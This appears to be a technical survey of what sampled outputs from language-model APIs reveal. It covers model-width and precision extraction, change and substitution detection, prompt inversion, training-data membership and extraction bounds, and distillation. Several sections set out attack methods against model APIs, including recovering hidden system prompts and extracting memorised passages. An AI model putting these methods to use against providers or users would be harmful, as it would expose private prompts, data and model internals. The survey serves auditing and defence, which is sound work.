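No one appears to have published a demonstration of recovering a production model's full output distribution by sampling. In 2023, Morris and colleagues concluded that sampling could recover the distribution with enough queries. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that there was no known way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias. Both statements are reasonable because sampling works in principle but usually takes an impractical number of queries to cover a full vocabulary.

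The closest published attempt is NightVision, an attack Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2026. It samples repeatedly at T = 2, but only to make more tokens appear. It requires the API to return the logprob of each chosen token and takes its values from these logprobs instead of counts, so a token has to appear only once per prompt, not hundreds of times.

The attack has four steps:

1. Search for prompts after which the model has no strong preference for any next token. Strings of five random characters from different writing systems work well.
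2. Sample up to a million tokens after each of 20,000 such prompts, and record each token's logprob.
3. Discard the prompts and tokens with the most missing values until the remaining table is complete.
4. Estimate the hidden width from the table's spectrum.

The choice of prompt mattered more than the temperature. In one example, the 100 most likely tokens after an ordinary low-entropy prompt had 95% of the probability at T = 1 and 34% at T = 2. After a well-chosen prompt, the top 100 had 68% at T = 1 and 14% at T = 2. The same kind of prompt would help a caller who receives only text and wants to see as many different tokens as possible.

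On 32 open models, the average error in the estimated width was 23%. For a model with a true width of 4,096, that error would mean an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. Four estimates were exact and twelve were within 10%, but the hardest models had errors of 49–64%. In a comparison limited to larger models, the average error was about 40%.

NightVision costs far more than extraction with logit bias. Where it reached an error of 30% or less, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method for APIs that report one logprob. A typical attack took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. Ellis and colleagues suggest better prompting could reduce the cost.

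These results suggest that a model's width would be hard to find from text alone. NightVision used logprobs with no sampling error, but the spectrum still declined smoothly instead of dropping sharply, so the researchers had to look for a subtle change in the curve's shape. For some models, even a million draws per prompt produced too few shared tokens to reveal the full width. Estimating the logprobs from counts would add much more noise.

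### Reading numerical precision from 20 logprobs

Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that logprobs can also reveal the number format in which a model stores its logits. Each format can represent only certain values. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, while in the 32-bit format FP32 they are about 0.0000001 apart.

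A logprob is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the response. The researchers searched for a constant that, when added back, turns all 20 logprobs into values that BF16 can represent. If the logits were in FP32, such a constant would be extremely unlikely to exist. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

This method needs only one API call, but the API must return logprobs. With text alone, the caller would have to measure the gaps between logits precisely enough to see the BF16 spacing. For 20 equally likely tokens at T = 1, reducing the error to 0.001 takes 40 million draws. Larger logits would require fewer draws, because the BF16 spacing grows to 0.125 for values between 16 and 32. About 400,000 draws would reduce the error to 0.01, which in principle is enough to see that the gaps are multiples of 0.125.

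## Identifying a model and detecting changes to it

Comparing two distributions takes far fewer samples than measuring either one accurately. An auditor can identify a model, or check whether an endpoint (one model at one provider) has changed, by comparing two sets of outputs, without any logits. The strongest published results for sampling are on this problem.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor chooses some prompts, collects completions from a reference and from the API, and tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. The reference can be a local copy of an open model or the same API at an earlier date.

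Long completions almost never repeat, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. If k is that number, x and x′ are reference completions, and y and y′ are API completions, the test statistic is

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is zero if completions match as often across the two samples as within them. For one-token completions it equals Σ(p_i − q_i)², so if the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the MMD is 0.02. For longer completions it is the sum of this quantity over all positions. The test therefore misses changes in how often tokens occur together if the token frequencies at each position stay the same.

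To get a p-value, the auditor can shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

In simulations, the researchers used 25 prompts made from Wikipedia passages and drew an average of ten 50-token completions per prompt at T = 1. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% for versions of five models with watermarks or lower-precision weights. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. More than half the time, it detected a fine-tuning run of only 42 steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between some Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

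In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights, and 11 did. Each test cost less than $1. The outputs of one host's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. That host's sample completions varied less than the reference model's, so the cause could have been a lower temperature or truncation rather than a different model.

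Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that offer access to commercial models. It cautions that a pass does not prove that a service is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Why border inputs are so sensitive

Continuously monitoring many endpoints is expensive when each check takes hundreds of long completions. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost with Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which looks for prompts whose first output token is unusually sensitive to small changes in the model.

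Suppose the top two tokens' logits differ by 0.01. At T = 0.01, dividing by the temperature makes the gap 1, so the odds are e to 1, or 73% to 27%. If an update lowers the first token's logit by 0.02 relative to the second's, the odds reverse. About 15 draws before the update and 15 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. At T = 1, the same update lowers the first token's probability only from 50.25% to 49.75%, and detecting it at the same rates would take about 157,000 draws before and 157,000 after.

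Chauvin and colleagues derive a general formula for how detectable a small change is. Let v_i be the rate at which token i's logit changes as the model's weights move in some direction. In a simplified notation, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR² = Var(v)/T²

where the variance is over tokens drawn with their probabilities at temperature T. For a change of a given size, the number of draws needed is proportional to 1/SNR².

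With only two tokens, the variance is p(1−p) times the squared rate at which their gap changes. The table shows p(1−p)/T² for three gaps.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 1,966 | about 10⁻⁸³ |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 45 | effectively 0 |

When one token leads by a fixed gap Δ, p(1−p) shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/T) as the temperature T falls. This is faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal-to-noise ratio tends to zero. The model then gives the same token before and after a small change, so sampling cannot detect the change. In an exact tie, p(1−p) stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tied tokens and almost every direction of change. In a near tie, the ratio rises as the temperature falls to about 0.42Δ, then drops.

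If logits were exact real numbers, ties would almost never happen. The researchers attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to small variations in the logits between identical requests. Rounding can easily produce ties in a coarse number format such as BF16.

The method loses most of its advantage if the API fixes the temperature. At T = 1, an exact tie is only about 2.4 times as informative as a gap of 2. Combining draws at T = 1 to imitate a low temperature doesn't help, because it adds no information.

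### Finding and monitoring border inputs

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature available. Any prompt that produces more than one output is a border input. Three draws reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two draws. If 1% of prompts have such a tie, finding one takes about 400 draws on average with two or three draws per prompt, and 456 with four. Three draws per prompt is the best choice unless over 75% of prompts are border inputs.

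Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. On most production APIs, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. They found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints with 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. Including models that had to produce some reasoning first raised this to 78%. On two endpoints, the researchers could not see the first token because the reasoning was hidden. The sample excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which leaves out most flagship models.

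Border inputs mostly don't carry over between models, so the auditor has to search for them separately for each model. When two providers served the same model, a border input on one had 2.4 times the odds of other prompts of being a border input on the other. For different models, the ratio was only 1.07.

Once the auditor has a border input, the simplest test is to record which tokens appear in a reference sample and raise an alarm if a later sample contains a different set. This almost never misses a tie that has collapsed to one token, because the reference sample will contain both. But it raises many false alarms when the later sample is small. With an even two-way tie, three new draws all return the same token a quarter of the time, which triggers an alarm even if nothing has changed.

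Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs, with 50 reference draws and three new draws for each, and averaged the total variation distance between the old and new samples. For even two-way ties, the expected average is about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if every tie has collapsed to one of its two tokens. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 only if all three new draws for each input were the same token, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Hourly checks would still produce about nine such false alarms a year, so it makes sense to require a change to persist across several checks.

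The researchers measured accuracy on TinyChange, a benchmark of open models altered slightly by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. Their score is the chance that a changed model looks more different from the reference than an unchanged one does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. B3IT scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best black-box method, a version of model equality testing at T = 0, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. The researchers base their claim that B3IT costs about one thirtieth as much on this comparison. B3IT scored 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

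The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched an entry in the host's public changelog about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. The other seven have no direct confirmation, so the trial doesn't establish the false-alarm rate on live services.

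### Tracking logprobs instead

An auditor who can read logprobs doesn't need border inputs, because small shifts in the logits show up directly in the logprobs. In the earlier paper *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the one-letter prompt "x" and requested a single output token with its top logprobs. They averaged each token's logprob over each of two periods, then took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They used a permutation test to compute the p-value.

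Averaging is necessary because logprobs vary slightly between identical requests. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two averages of ten requests has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a shift of 0.02 would be clear.

On an earlier set of TinyChange models, this method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. One request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The $2.20 for B3IT isn't directly comparable because it pays for 15 requests an hour. The main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned logprobs.

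The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Detecting a change does not reveal its cause. In one case, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

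Providers can also obstruct this kind of monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the original model. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues has a similar weakness, since they did not evaluate it against a provider who knows the method and reroutes selected prompts.

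### Honest differences and partial substitution

Two honest hosts can serve the same model and still produce different distributions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their test detected a difference in 14. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the software that runs the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also found large differences in stability between providers of the same model, and within single providers. A sensitive test can therefore correctly detect a difference and still lead a customer to conclude wrongly that the host has substituted a cheaper model.

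Their test, IRIS, goes further than most by trying to identify the substitute. It asks for random digits or strings, because models have different biases when they try to be random, and trains a classifier on outputs from known models. It can also estimate the share of requests that a host sends to a known substitute. If a fraction a of the real model's answers look suspicious, a fraction q of the substitute's do, and the auditor observes a fraction f, the estimated share is

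(f − a)/(q − a)

With a = 0.02, q = 0.50 and f = 0.164, the estimate is 30%. On commercial models that the classifier could distinguish well enough, IRIS detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

A smaller share is harder to distinguish from an honest host's unusual settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this for open models by scoring each response with a local copy. For each token, it calculates the surprisal s (the negative log probability), along with its expected value H and variance σ² under the local model. A response's score is

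z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The method chooses the temperature at which the scores across all responses add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of settings an honest provider might use, which tend to shift all the scores together. It then counts responses with a score above 3, since text from a substitute model tends to remain surprising at any temperature. The alarm threshold comes from running the local model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

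With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model equality testing and the rank-based test had zero power in the comparisons that included them, after the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest configurations. With default settings, the new method never detected a 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release when the responses came from the developer's own platform.

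### Testing whether one model derives from another

A developer who suspects that someone is serving a fine-tuned copy of her open model can't rely on similar outputs as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* compared Pythia-1.4B, an open model, with a separately trained sibling and with a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-1.4B's outputs matched the sibling's 80% of the time and the fine-tuned version's 77% of the time.

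The order of the training data is better evidence. Models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and traces of this order survive fine-tuning. The developer obtains the suspect model's probabilities for many training texts and calculates the Spearman correlation, ρ, between those probabilities and the texts' positions in training. If she shuffled her data randomly, an unrelated model's probabilities don't depend on the order, so the p-value is valid whatever the texts contain.

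The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. For a correlation ρ and n texts, the test statistic is approximately ρ√n. If the correlation is 0.01, 100,000 texts give a statistic of 3.2, or a p-value of about 0.0008. A million texts give a statistic of 10, which is overwhelming evidence. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting the log probabilities that an independent model gives to the same texts removes much of this noise and reduces the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

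The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In the three with the weakest evidence, the fine-tuning that hid the model's origin had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that one published Pythia model was mislabeled, because its probabilities followed the training order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

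Those results used exact probabilities. If the suspect API returns only text, rough estimates from a few draws per prefix are enough, and the developer doesn't need control over the temperature. The larger obstacle is that the test requires the training data in the order it was used, which few companies publish. A company can run the test privately on its own records. To let outsiders verify the result, the researchers suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

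## What sampled distributions reveal about prompts, training data and behaviour

Sampling can help reconstruct a hidden prompt, show whether a text was in the training data, or reveal behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to find. Whole responses are often more useful for these purposes than an estimated next-token distribution. The strongest methods that use distributions need far more precision than counting sampled tokens can provide.

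### Hidden prompts

A model computes its logits from a vector that depends on the whole prompt, so a change to an early word slightly shifts the logits at much later positions. To measure this, Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of likely next tokens hardly changed. But when the researchers compared the full distributions as 16-bit numbers, many bits still differed. Much of the remaining information about the word was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

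They then trained an inverter, a model that reconstructs a prompt from one full next-token distribution, on about 2.3 million prompts. This 2023 method was the first of its kind. It recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly for Llama-2 7B and 23% for the chat version. Many of the other reconstructions had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

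The inverter worked poorly unless it received almost the entire distribution, which is a serious problem for someone who has only counts. (For APIs that hide probabilities, the researchers relied on logit bias.)

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improved on this in 2025 with PILS, a method that uses the distributions at many positions in the response. Later positions help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" after the response used "fear".

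PILS can use many positions because a model's logits have low rank. For a model with hidden width d, PILS needs the logprobs of only d + 1 suitable tokens at each position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of logprobs per position from 100,277 to about 4,600.

Sample counts can't practically replace these logprobs. Measuring 5,000 tokens at one position takes about 17 million draws by the earlier estimate, so 64 positions would take over a billion.

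A caller who has only text can train a model to recover a hidden prompt from the responses. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) does this with output2prompt and tests it on responses sampled at a temperature of 1.5. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), output2prompt encodes several responses to the same hidden prompt separately and then combines the encodings.

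The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The first column of results is for prompts similar to the training data, and the other two are for prompts from different sources.

| What the inverter receives | Similar prompts | Coding prompts | Helpfulness and safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text response | 0 | not reported | not reported |
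| Several text responses (output2prompt) | 21 | 17 | 1 |
| One full distribution | 23 | 8 | 7 |
| Distributions at 64 positions (PILS) | 51 | 61 | 13 |

Several ordinary responses were therefore about as informative as one exact distribution for the first set of prompts, and more informative for coding prompts. Text-based inverters also transfer better to other models. With both inverters trained on Llama 2 Chat and tested on Mistral 7B Instruct, output2prompt scored 61 out of 100 for word overlap and PILS scored 38.

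System prompts are much harder to recover. On the same measure, PILS scored 89 for ordinary prompts similar to its training data, but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, where Output2prompt scored 25 and 32. The PILS researchers think system prompts are harder to recover because developers train chat models not to reveal their instructions.

Newer methods need fewer responses to recover a prompt. *PTP* (2026) describes an inverter that uses a single text response and works on models it was not trained on. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses one response for a user prompt and several for a system prompt, but it assumes that the attacker also has the model's weights.

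Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method could reliably recover a prompt from text or logits alone. Their search recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from logits without a false positive, but it also needs the model's weights. For a caller without the weights, a reconstructed prompt is best treated as a guess, especially if it contains names or numbers.

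### Membership in the training data

Researchers usually judge a membership test by its AUC, which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only sampled text to test whether a model was trained on a given text. They give the model the first half of the text and draw 50 or 100 continuations. They then measure how much of the real second half is covered by runs of words that also appear in each continuation, and combine the scores, for example by taking the highest.

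For excerpts from books, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.91 on three GPT-3.5 models. Sampling more continuations raised the AUC, and temperatures near 1 worked best. A higher temperature makes the continuations more varied, but it also makes the model less likely to reproduce a memorised passage exactly.

These scores may overstate how well the test detects training data. In one Wikipedia benchmark, the training texts are articles written before 2017 and the others were written after March 2024, so the two groups also differ in topic and date. The AUC on this benchmark was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o, but it fell to 0.57 and 0.55 when Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles. Their conclusion that newer models are harder to test depends on the benchmark. GPT-3.5 models scored slightly higher than GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the second benchmark but much lower on the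 first.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* takes the other approach and estimates the probability of each word from repeated draws. On Pythia-6.9B, these estimates alone gave an AUC of only 0.59 for short passages. The researchers raised it to 0.85 by repeating the estimate with other passages placed before the text. Let LL₀ be the text's estimated average log probability on its own, LL_m its value after passages known to be in the training data, and LL_n its value after passages known not to be. The score is

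(LL_n − LL_m) / LL₀

This requires three sets of draws, so a 25-word text takes 7,500 draws at 100 per word in each set. The AUC stopped improving at about 70 per word. The test also depends on knowing which passages were in the training data. When the researchers put three of the seven passages in each group into the wrong group, the AUC fell to 0.49. The extra passages may work partly by helping the model recognise when a text was written, in which case some of the improvement would come from dates rather than membership.

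With only ten draws per word, the test's AUC was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.66 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 67% of the training texts for GPT-5-Chat. That is a strong result on a benchmark with equal numbers of training and non-training texts, but it would be weak evidence about a text from a large collection with few training texts. If 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training data, the test would flag about 67 of those 100 and 495 of the others, so only 12% of the flagged texts would be training data.

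These tests would be cheaper with logprobs but don't require them. The word-level test matched or beat many logprob-based tests on open models. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that PETAL, a text-only test, performed on par with logprob-based tests on five open models. In the word-level study's comparison, however, PETAL had an average AUC of 0.64 for short passages, against 0.85 for the study's own test.

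Recovering the training examples themselves is harder. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to recover the instructions and responses that a company used to fine-tune a model. They assume the attacker already knows at least part of the instruction or the response in each pair. Their method needs the probabilities of generated tokens as well as the text. It uses these probabilities to find points where the model might have continued differently, then compares the alternatives with a base model's output. Its reconstructions were on average about 10% better than those from prompting the model alone.

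### How many attempts it takes to extract a passage

Liu and colleagues prove that a low risk of membership inference does not guarantee a low risk of extraction, or vice versa. A model may readily output a standard legal notice even if a particular copy was never in its training data, and a membership test may detect a text that the model would almost never reproduce. Liu and colleagues measure extraction risk by how many attempts an attacker would need to get a protected passage word for word from the API.

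Their bound uses only each token's rank. Suppose the next token of the passage is the r-th most likely and has probability p after temperature and top-k. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, and any top-k setting that keeps this token also keeps the r − 1 tokens above it. At least r tokens therefore have a probability of p or more. Since probabilities sum to at most 1, r·p ≤ 1, so

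p ≤ 1/r

To get close to this bound, an attacker would set k = r and make the remaining tokens almost equally likely, which happens as T grows. The paper's main text explains this correctly, but the proof in the appendix mistakenly has T approaching 0, where the top token takes all the probability. The bound still holds despite this error.

In the toy model, "falling" is the third most likely token. With k = 3, its probability is 0.00004 at T = 0.5, 0.0059 at T = 1, 0.057 at T = 2 and 0.32 at T = 50, approaching 1/3 as T increases. An API that caps T at 2 would therefore keep an attacker's chance of sampling this token well below that limit.

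For a passage whose tokens have ranks r_t, the chance that one attempt succeeds is at most the product of the separate limits, Π 1/r_t. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then at most

1 − (1 − Π 1/r_t)ⁿ

If a ten-token passage has eight tokens ranked first, one ranked second and one ranked fifth, a single attempt reproduces it with probability at most 10%, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability at most 65%. If every token is ranked first, the bound is 100%, and always taking the most likely token reproduces the passage in one attempt.

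The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker chooses a different k for each token and knows every token's rank, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. An ordinary request uses the same settings throughout. With k = 5 and a very high temperature, all ten tokens in the example would have a probability of about 1/5, and the passage would appear about once in 10 million attempts. A more moderate temperature would make the passage more likely, but no single setting is best for every token.

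This kind of attack needs only sampled text and control over decoding. To calculate the bound, an auditor needs the rank of every token in the passage, which a developer can get by running the model over it once, without sampling.

Testing one fixed configuration can underestimate the risk of extraction. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on about 900,000 overlapping 50-token passages of web text. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, only about 1.5% were extractable even with 100,000 attempts, because the other passages each contained at least one token outside the top 40. Those passages could still appear under a larger k.

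### Uncertainty and rare behaviour

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Sampling is enough to test this, but too few draws can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model gives its most likely answer to every question with probability 0.7, and that answer is correct for 70% of the questions. With ten draws per question, that answer will appear at least nine times on about 15% of questions. The model's estimated confidence on those questions is at least 90%, but only 70% of its most likely answers to them are correct. With 100 draws per question, the estimate would almost never reach 90%.

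Rare outputs need many more draws. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability 0.001, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 draws is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a model gives a particular answer to a prompt 0.1% of the time, a tester who draws 1,000 independent samples has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 2,995 draws, while 100 draws would show it only about 10% of the time. If users sent the same prompt a million times, the answer would appear about 1,000 times.

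Repeatedly sampling one prompt does not reveal other, more dangerous prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, the average rate of harmful answers across all prompts is 0.00005. A tester who sends 1,000 different prompts has about a 90% chance of not including the harmful one, however many times each prompt is sampled.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem by estimating the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of users. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

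These forecasts would be harder to make from sampled text alone. With 1,000 draws per query, a probability of one in a million looks the same as zero, so much of the trend would be missing.

### Why a high-temperature rate is not the deployed rate

Testers can make rare answers appear sooner by raising the temperature, but this changes the distribution they are measuring. In the toy model, "seven" appears about once in 216 draws at T = 2 and once in 25,000 at T = 1. Reporting the first figure as the risk to users at T = 1 would overstate that risk by a factor of more than 100.

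For a single token, the tester can convert the rate. Without truncation, raising each probability at temperature T to the power T and rescaling gives the probabilities at T = 1:

p_i(1) = p_i(T)ᵀ / Σ_j p_j(T)ᵀ

At T = 2, the toy probabilities are 0.686, 0.253, 0.056 and 0.0046. Their squares add up to 0.538. Dividing the square for "seven", 0.000021, by this sum gives its probability at T = 1, which is 0.00004, as expected. If the deployed service uses top-p, truncation could remove the token and make its true rate zero.

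The formula doesn't work for a whole answer, because the softmax rescales the probabilities separately at every position. Suppose a model starts its answer with X or Y, each with probability 0.5 at any temperature. After X there are two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 at T = 1, and 0.25 and 0.75 at T = 2. After Y there are four possible next tokens, each with probability 0.25 at any temperature.

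The rarer answer starting with X and any one answer starting with Y each have a probability of 12.5% at T = 2. At T = 1, the X answer has a probability of 5%, while the Y answer still has 12.5%. Applying the formula to whole answers would give about 7% for both. No formula that uses only an answer's own rate could be right for both, because their rates at T = 2 are identical.

If the API accepts prefill, a tester could convert the probability of one exact answer by sampling and converting each token in turn, then multiplying the results. This isn't practical for a behaviour such as "gives dangerous advice", which the model could express in an enormous number of ways. The simplest way to measure how often that happens in deployment is to sample complete answers at the deployed settings.

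### What repeated draws add to distillation

In distillation, sampling the teacher's next token several times gives the student more information than sampling it once, because repeated samples reveal which other tokens are likely under the teacher. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows that even a few samples can be a good replacement for the full distribution.

The researchers compared the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the student's weights, for several kinds of teacher output. With 12 randomly sampled tokens per position, the gradient was 4° away from the one computed from the full distribution. With the 12 most likely tokens and their probabilities, the difference was 58°, and with the top 300 it was still 30°. Students trained on sampled tokens were also better calibrated than those trained on the most likely tokens.

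Random sampling does better than top-k because its errors vary between positions and mostly cancel over a large batch, while top-k's errors don't cancel because it always leaves out the tail. But sampling would be expensive through a text-only API. Covering a million positions in existing text would take 12 million draws, each with the preceding text as input.

Most distillers train on complete answers, and extra draws give them a better chance of getting a correct one. If the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, four draws have a 76% chance of including at least one correct solution. The distiller can discard the wrong answers if it has a way to check them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that student accuracy rose as the number of queries increased from one to four times the number of prompts, although the gain was smaller when the teacher's outputs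 were more heavily perturbed. The draws also need to be independent. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), students improved much less when the provider replaced independent sampling with a scheme designed to limit copying.

With a fixed number of answers, the distiller has to choose between more prompts and more draws per prompt. A simple model favours more prompts. Let B be the variance of what the student learns between prompts, W the variance between answers to the same prompt, and N the total number of answers. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the average is

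(mB + W)/N

This is smallest at m = 1, because a second answer to the same prompt partly repeats what the first one taught.

Real training doesn't always follow this model. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared students trained on about the same number of sampled mathematics solutions, spread over different numbers of problems, from 128 solutions for each of 500 problems to four for each of 16,000. The researchers kept only correct solutions. The students' performance hardly depended on how many different problems they had seen. This may be because different solutions to the same problem still teach a student a lot about how to reason. The experiment didn't test sampling only one solution per problem, so it doesn't show whether the first few additional solutions matter.

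*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, where the student model learns from teacher feedback on its own answers. With the total number of answers fixed, neither more prompts nor more frequent resampling always helped. The best number of prompts depended on how often the student produced new answers.

Spreading draws over many prompts therefore makes the most sense when new prompts are cheap and cover skills that the student lacks. There is a clearer case against estimating individual next-token distributions. A thousand one-token draws give a rough distribution at only one position, and the distiller pays for the prompt many times unless it uses parallel completions. The same thousand output tokens could hold a complete worked solution, and in the experiment by Nie and colleagues, students learned far more from written solutions than from token probabilities.

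## Which API restrictions reduce the leakage

API restrictions mainly protect the probabilities of rare tokens. As long as a service returns independent samples of a single token, a caller can usually measure the logit gap between two likely tokens with about a thousand draws, whatever else the provider removes. The table shows how many draws it takes to measure two logit gaps to ±0.1 (one standard error) in the toy model with 100,000 tail tokens.

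| What the caller can use | "clear" (gap 2) | "seven" (gap 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs and logit bias | 1 request | 1 request |
| Logit bias at T = 0 | 8 requests | 8 requests |
| Logit bias at T = 1 | 400 draws | 430 draws |
| A block-list at T = 1 | 960 draws | 41,000 draws |
| Any temperature up to 2 | 960 draws | 223,000 draws |
| T = 1 only | 960 draws | 2.5 million draws |
| T = 0.5 only | 1,400 draws | 12 billion draws |
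| T = 1 only, top-k with k = 2 | 950 draws | impossible |

An assessor can build the same kind of table for a real API by running an open-weight model locally under that API's restrictions and comparing the estimates with the true logits.

### Logprobs and logit bias

If a provider removes logprobs, callers have to estimate probabilities from many samples instead of reading them from one response. This is easy for one prompt but takes far more requests for a long text, because the caller has to repeat the sampling at every token. Attacks that use the probability of each generated token, such as Li and Wang's method for recovering fine-tuning data, no longer work as published. Honest users also lose an easy way to measure a model's confidence, set classification thresholds and notice when the model changes.

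Removing logit bias protects rare tokens much more, as the table shows, and blocks the method that Carlini and colleagues used to extract a model's final layer. But developers use logit bias to enforce output formats, ban words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

One compromise is to reject requests that use logit bias and logprobs together. Carlini and colleagues' best attack without logprobs needed about 15 times as many queries, so this rule makes the attack harder while keeping both features. In 2023, OpenAI similarly stopped callers from combining logprobs with an option that echoed the prompt. A provider could also limit the number of logit-bias requests for each prompt, so that a caller can't collect enough logits to find the hidden width. But the provider would have to record everyone's prompts, and someone with several accounts could still exceed the limit.

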